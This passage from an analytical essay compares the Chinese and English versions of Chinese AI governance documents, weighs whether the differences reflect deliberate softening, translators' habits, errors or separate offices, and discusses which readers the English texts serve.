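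Softening doesn't explain the missing jurisdiction phrase. A promise to accept other countries' jurisdiction is reassuring, so someone trying to make China sound agreeable would have kept it. Someone might have cut it to protect Chinese companies, but the cut would give them little protection while the promise remained in the public Chinese text. The Shanghai Declaration, issued less than nine months later, didn't include the promise in either language. Officials may have stopped supporting the idea, but a different body issued the Declaration, and it may simply be less detailed.

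The differences are weak evidence that China softens its accusations and firms up its promises to look reasonable and responsible, because only some of them fit that pattern. The loss of "maliciously" fits, as does the Framework's claim that developers "will be required" to test for loss of control, but the first change came from the foreign ministry and the second from TC260. The ministry also weakened one promise, by dropping "actively" from China's support for a UN body, and lost another in the jurisdiction phrase.

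#### House style

Translators' habits explain many small changes. The English Initiative also drops other modifiers, so its two omissions of "maliciously" are consistent with the rest of the translation. A habit of hedging can account for most of the extra "may" and "could" in the Framework.

The missing jurisdiction phrase is harder to put down to habit, unless someone took it for a repetition.

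The English version of the capacity-building plan adds "fellow" before "developing countries" ten times, too regularly to be an accident. The translators may have used a stock phrase automatically, or somebody may have told them to use it. Either way, the word presents China as a developing country, which can send a political message even if the translators weren't thinking about politics.

#### Error

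Some differences are almost certainly mistakes, because nobody gains from them. Examples include "social security" in the Initiative, "without insufficient management" in the Framework, and the misspelling on the contents page of version 3.0.

An innocent mistake can look exactly like censorship. CSET, for example, accidentally dropped the sentence about China's weaknesses from Xi's 2025 remarks on AI. This is probably the best evidence against assuming that a politically interesting omission must be deliberate, although it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

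The Chinese text may also have changed after the translators had finished. By launch day, the ministry had already settled on the English phrase about obstructing other countries' AI development. If the drafters then added "maliciously" and the jurisdiction phrase to the Chinese, and nobody updated the English, that would explain three of the five substantive differences. This is speculation, though, and almost any omission could have come about this way.

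Error struggles with the regular changes. Chance might remove "maliciously" twice, but it wouldn't add "fellow" ten times.

#### Different offices

The simplest explanation for the difference between the ministry and TC260 is that they are separate organisations. Diplomats have more practice at wording complaints about other countries than a standards committee, which works on technical documents. TC260's translators may have kept "maliciously" because it was in the Chinese and nobody asked them to consider how the US government would react.

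However, the wording also varies within each body. The foreign ministry moved from "secure" to "safety" within a year, and Xinhua's two English accounts of Xi's 2025 remarks differ from each other. The involvement of separate offices also explains only where the wording changes, not why. If the ministry removes "maliciously" and TC260 doesn't, the ministry might still be softening its English on purpose.

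The most likely explanation for most of the differences is therefore that several offices translate by habit, under time pressure and with uneven checking. The omission of "maliciously" is the only difference for which it remains a serious possibility that the foreign ministry deliberately softened the text.

### Is the Framework for readers in China?

Sheehan and Singer ask whether Framework 2.0 is mainly for foreign or domestic readers, because the answer affects how much weight to give it. If it is mainly for foreigners, it is best read as part of China's AI diplomacy. If it is mainly for people in China, it is more likely to show what officials and experts really think about AI risks and which rules are coming.

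Some evidence suggests that foreigners were among the intended readers. Version 2.0 describes the first edition as a way to implement the Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Both editions came with official English versions, and a few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats.

Sheehan and Singer have stronger evidence that the Framework is meant for domestic readers. The first edition led to work on Chinese standards within months, and some of those standards are now in force. The second came out during China's cybersecurity week, which they call "thoroughly domestic", rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN, China instead presented a loosely worded "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that encouraged other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing. Sheehan and Singer conclude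 that the Framework is mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. Abroad, it serves as an example of a Chinese approach rather than as preparation for any particular agreement.

The standards are the strongest evidence for this argument, since a document written for show wouldn't need them. The list of contributors also supports it, since Sheehan and Singer note that it includes Alibaba and Huawei, which will have to follow any resulting rules. The release date is weaker evidence, because an annual event is a convenient deadline whoever the readers are. Still, TC260 used the same event again for version 3.0 in 2026.

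The existence of an English version is weak evidence against a mainly domestic purpose, because Chinese standards committees routinely translate their documents. But Sheehan and Singer don't address who the English version is for. Even if a document is mainly domestic, its English version may have only foreign readers. A Chinese regulator has no use for the 80 or so English pages of version 3.0.

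If the English is a by-product of a domestic document, probably nobody adapted it much for foreign readers, and it should contain awkward, literal translations of political terms, uneven use of "may" and "will", and uncorrected mistakes. The Framework has all of these. "Will be required" was probably not meant to impress foreigners with China's strictness, because an editor polishing the text for that purpose would surely have noticed the mistaken phrase "without insufficient management" in a passage about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

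### Three foreign audiences

The English versions might be meant for governments of developing countries, Western governments, or AI safety researchers and standards bodies. In the table, a change "suits" readers if it makes the text more welcome or useful to them, and "hurts" if it does the opposite. A dash means the change makes little difference.

| Change in the English | Developing-country governments | Western governments | Safety researchers and standards bodies |
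|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to accept jurisdiction | hurts | – | – |
| No "maliciously" | – | suits | – |
| Countries "should have" equal rights to AI | hurts | suits | – |
| "Fellow" developing countries | suits | – | – |
| "Safety" instead of "security" for AI | – | suits | suits |
| Testing "will be required" | – | suits | suits |
| "May" for both remote and expected dangers | – | – | hurts |
| "Social security" | – | – | – |

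#### Developing-country governments

The Initiative is obviously aimed at developing countries, since it was launched at the Belt and Road Forum and promises help. The repeated "fellow" in the capacity-building plan also suits these readers, as does the Action Plan's firmer claim that AI "is" a public good.

Yet the missing jurisdiction phrase would matter most to these same governments, because many of them will be buying Chinese AI. If the foreign ministry had adapted the English for countries that import AI, this is one of the last phrases it would have cut.

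Bell's suggestion that smaller countries get worse translations would fit this, but Bell makes it very cautiously, and every country got the same English text. It is safer to conclude that the Initiative's content is for developing countries but its English wording shows no special care for them.

#### Western governments

The changes best fit Western governments as the intended readers. These governments would prefer a text that doesn't accuse them of malice and that treats equal access to AI as a goal rather than an existing right. "We would like to suggest" is a polite way to address them two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Later texts add terms that Western governments commonly use, including "multi-stakeholder" in the Action Plan.

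The table makes this theory look slightly stronger than it is, because it lists only what changed. The English Initiative keeps its complaints about exclusive groups and technological monopolies, so officials in Washington would still have seen that these were about them. Western governments can also check the Chinese text more easily than most. Softer English offers little protection from scrutiny by the State Department, whose head tells his staff not to trust it. It might work better on journalists and politicians, who usually see the English first.

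#### Safety researchers and standards bodies

The Framework is the natural text for people who work on AI safety, and a promise of compulsory testing would please many of them.

But the translation is least reliable in the passages on loss of control and weapons, which these readers would read most closely. Anyone translating with them in mind would have checked those passages with a specialist.

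#### Changes that suit nobody

Some changes fit none of the three audiences. Examples are "social security", "strictly enforce" in the Action Plan where the Chinese has "comply with", and the two English names for the same group of risks in version 3.0. These are a reason for caution about the other changes, because with three possible audiences and dozens of changes, some will fit an audience by chance.

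It's also possible that the translators weren't thinking much about foreign readers, as some of Hu's interviews suggest. On this view, an English version exists because an important document ought to have one, and it is good enough once a supervisor approves it.

### Evidence that could show intent

An omission in the English version doesn't by itself show intent, because censorship, a translator's mistake or a late change to the Chinese text could each produce the same omission. A reader can cite who benefits as evidence that it was deliberate, but people can also benefit from accidental omissions.

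More examples would help somewhat. The foreign ministry publishes its press conferences in both languages, so a researcher could count how often the English drops words like "maliciously" and "wantonly" from accusations, and how often it drops equally dispensable adverbs from praise of China. If the accusing words disappeared far more often, chance or a general dislike of adverbs would not explain the difference well. The count would show that the ministry has a practice of dropping them, but not who started it or why.

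Dated drafts would be much better evidence about a single phrase. They could show whether a reviewer deliberately cut the duty to accept jurisdiction from an early English draft of the Initiative, or whether the duty was added to the Chinese after the English was finished, in which case probably nobody chose to leave it out. The nearest public substitute is the ministry's launch-day summary. A Chinese version without "maliciously" (恶意) would be weak evidence that the word was added late, because summaries leave words out anyway.

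Translators could also explain the differences, and Mokry recommends talking to them. Hu's interviews show that they will discuss awkward cases. Current ministry translators have good reason to insist that their translations are always faithful, so retired ones may be more useful. Even a frank translator might not know why a senior reviewer removed a phrase.

Official versions in French, Arabic or Spanish could be the most practical test, provided that they were translated from the Chinese, which rules out the UN's Arabic text. For other versions, mistakes shared with the English version can reveal the source. If a French Initiative used *sécurité sociale* (the welfare system) where the Chinese means the safety of society, it would almost certainly have been translated from the English. Its lack of a jurisdiction phrase would then be expected.

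If a Spanish version translated "the safety of society" correctly and included the jurisdiction phrase, that would suggest the phrase was left out only in the English, most likely by accident. If several versions translated separately from the Chinese all lacked the phrase, an accident would be unlikely. Either the translators would have been told to leave it out, or it would have been added to the Chinese too late to reach any of them.
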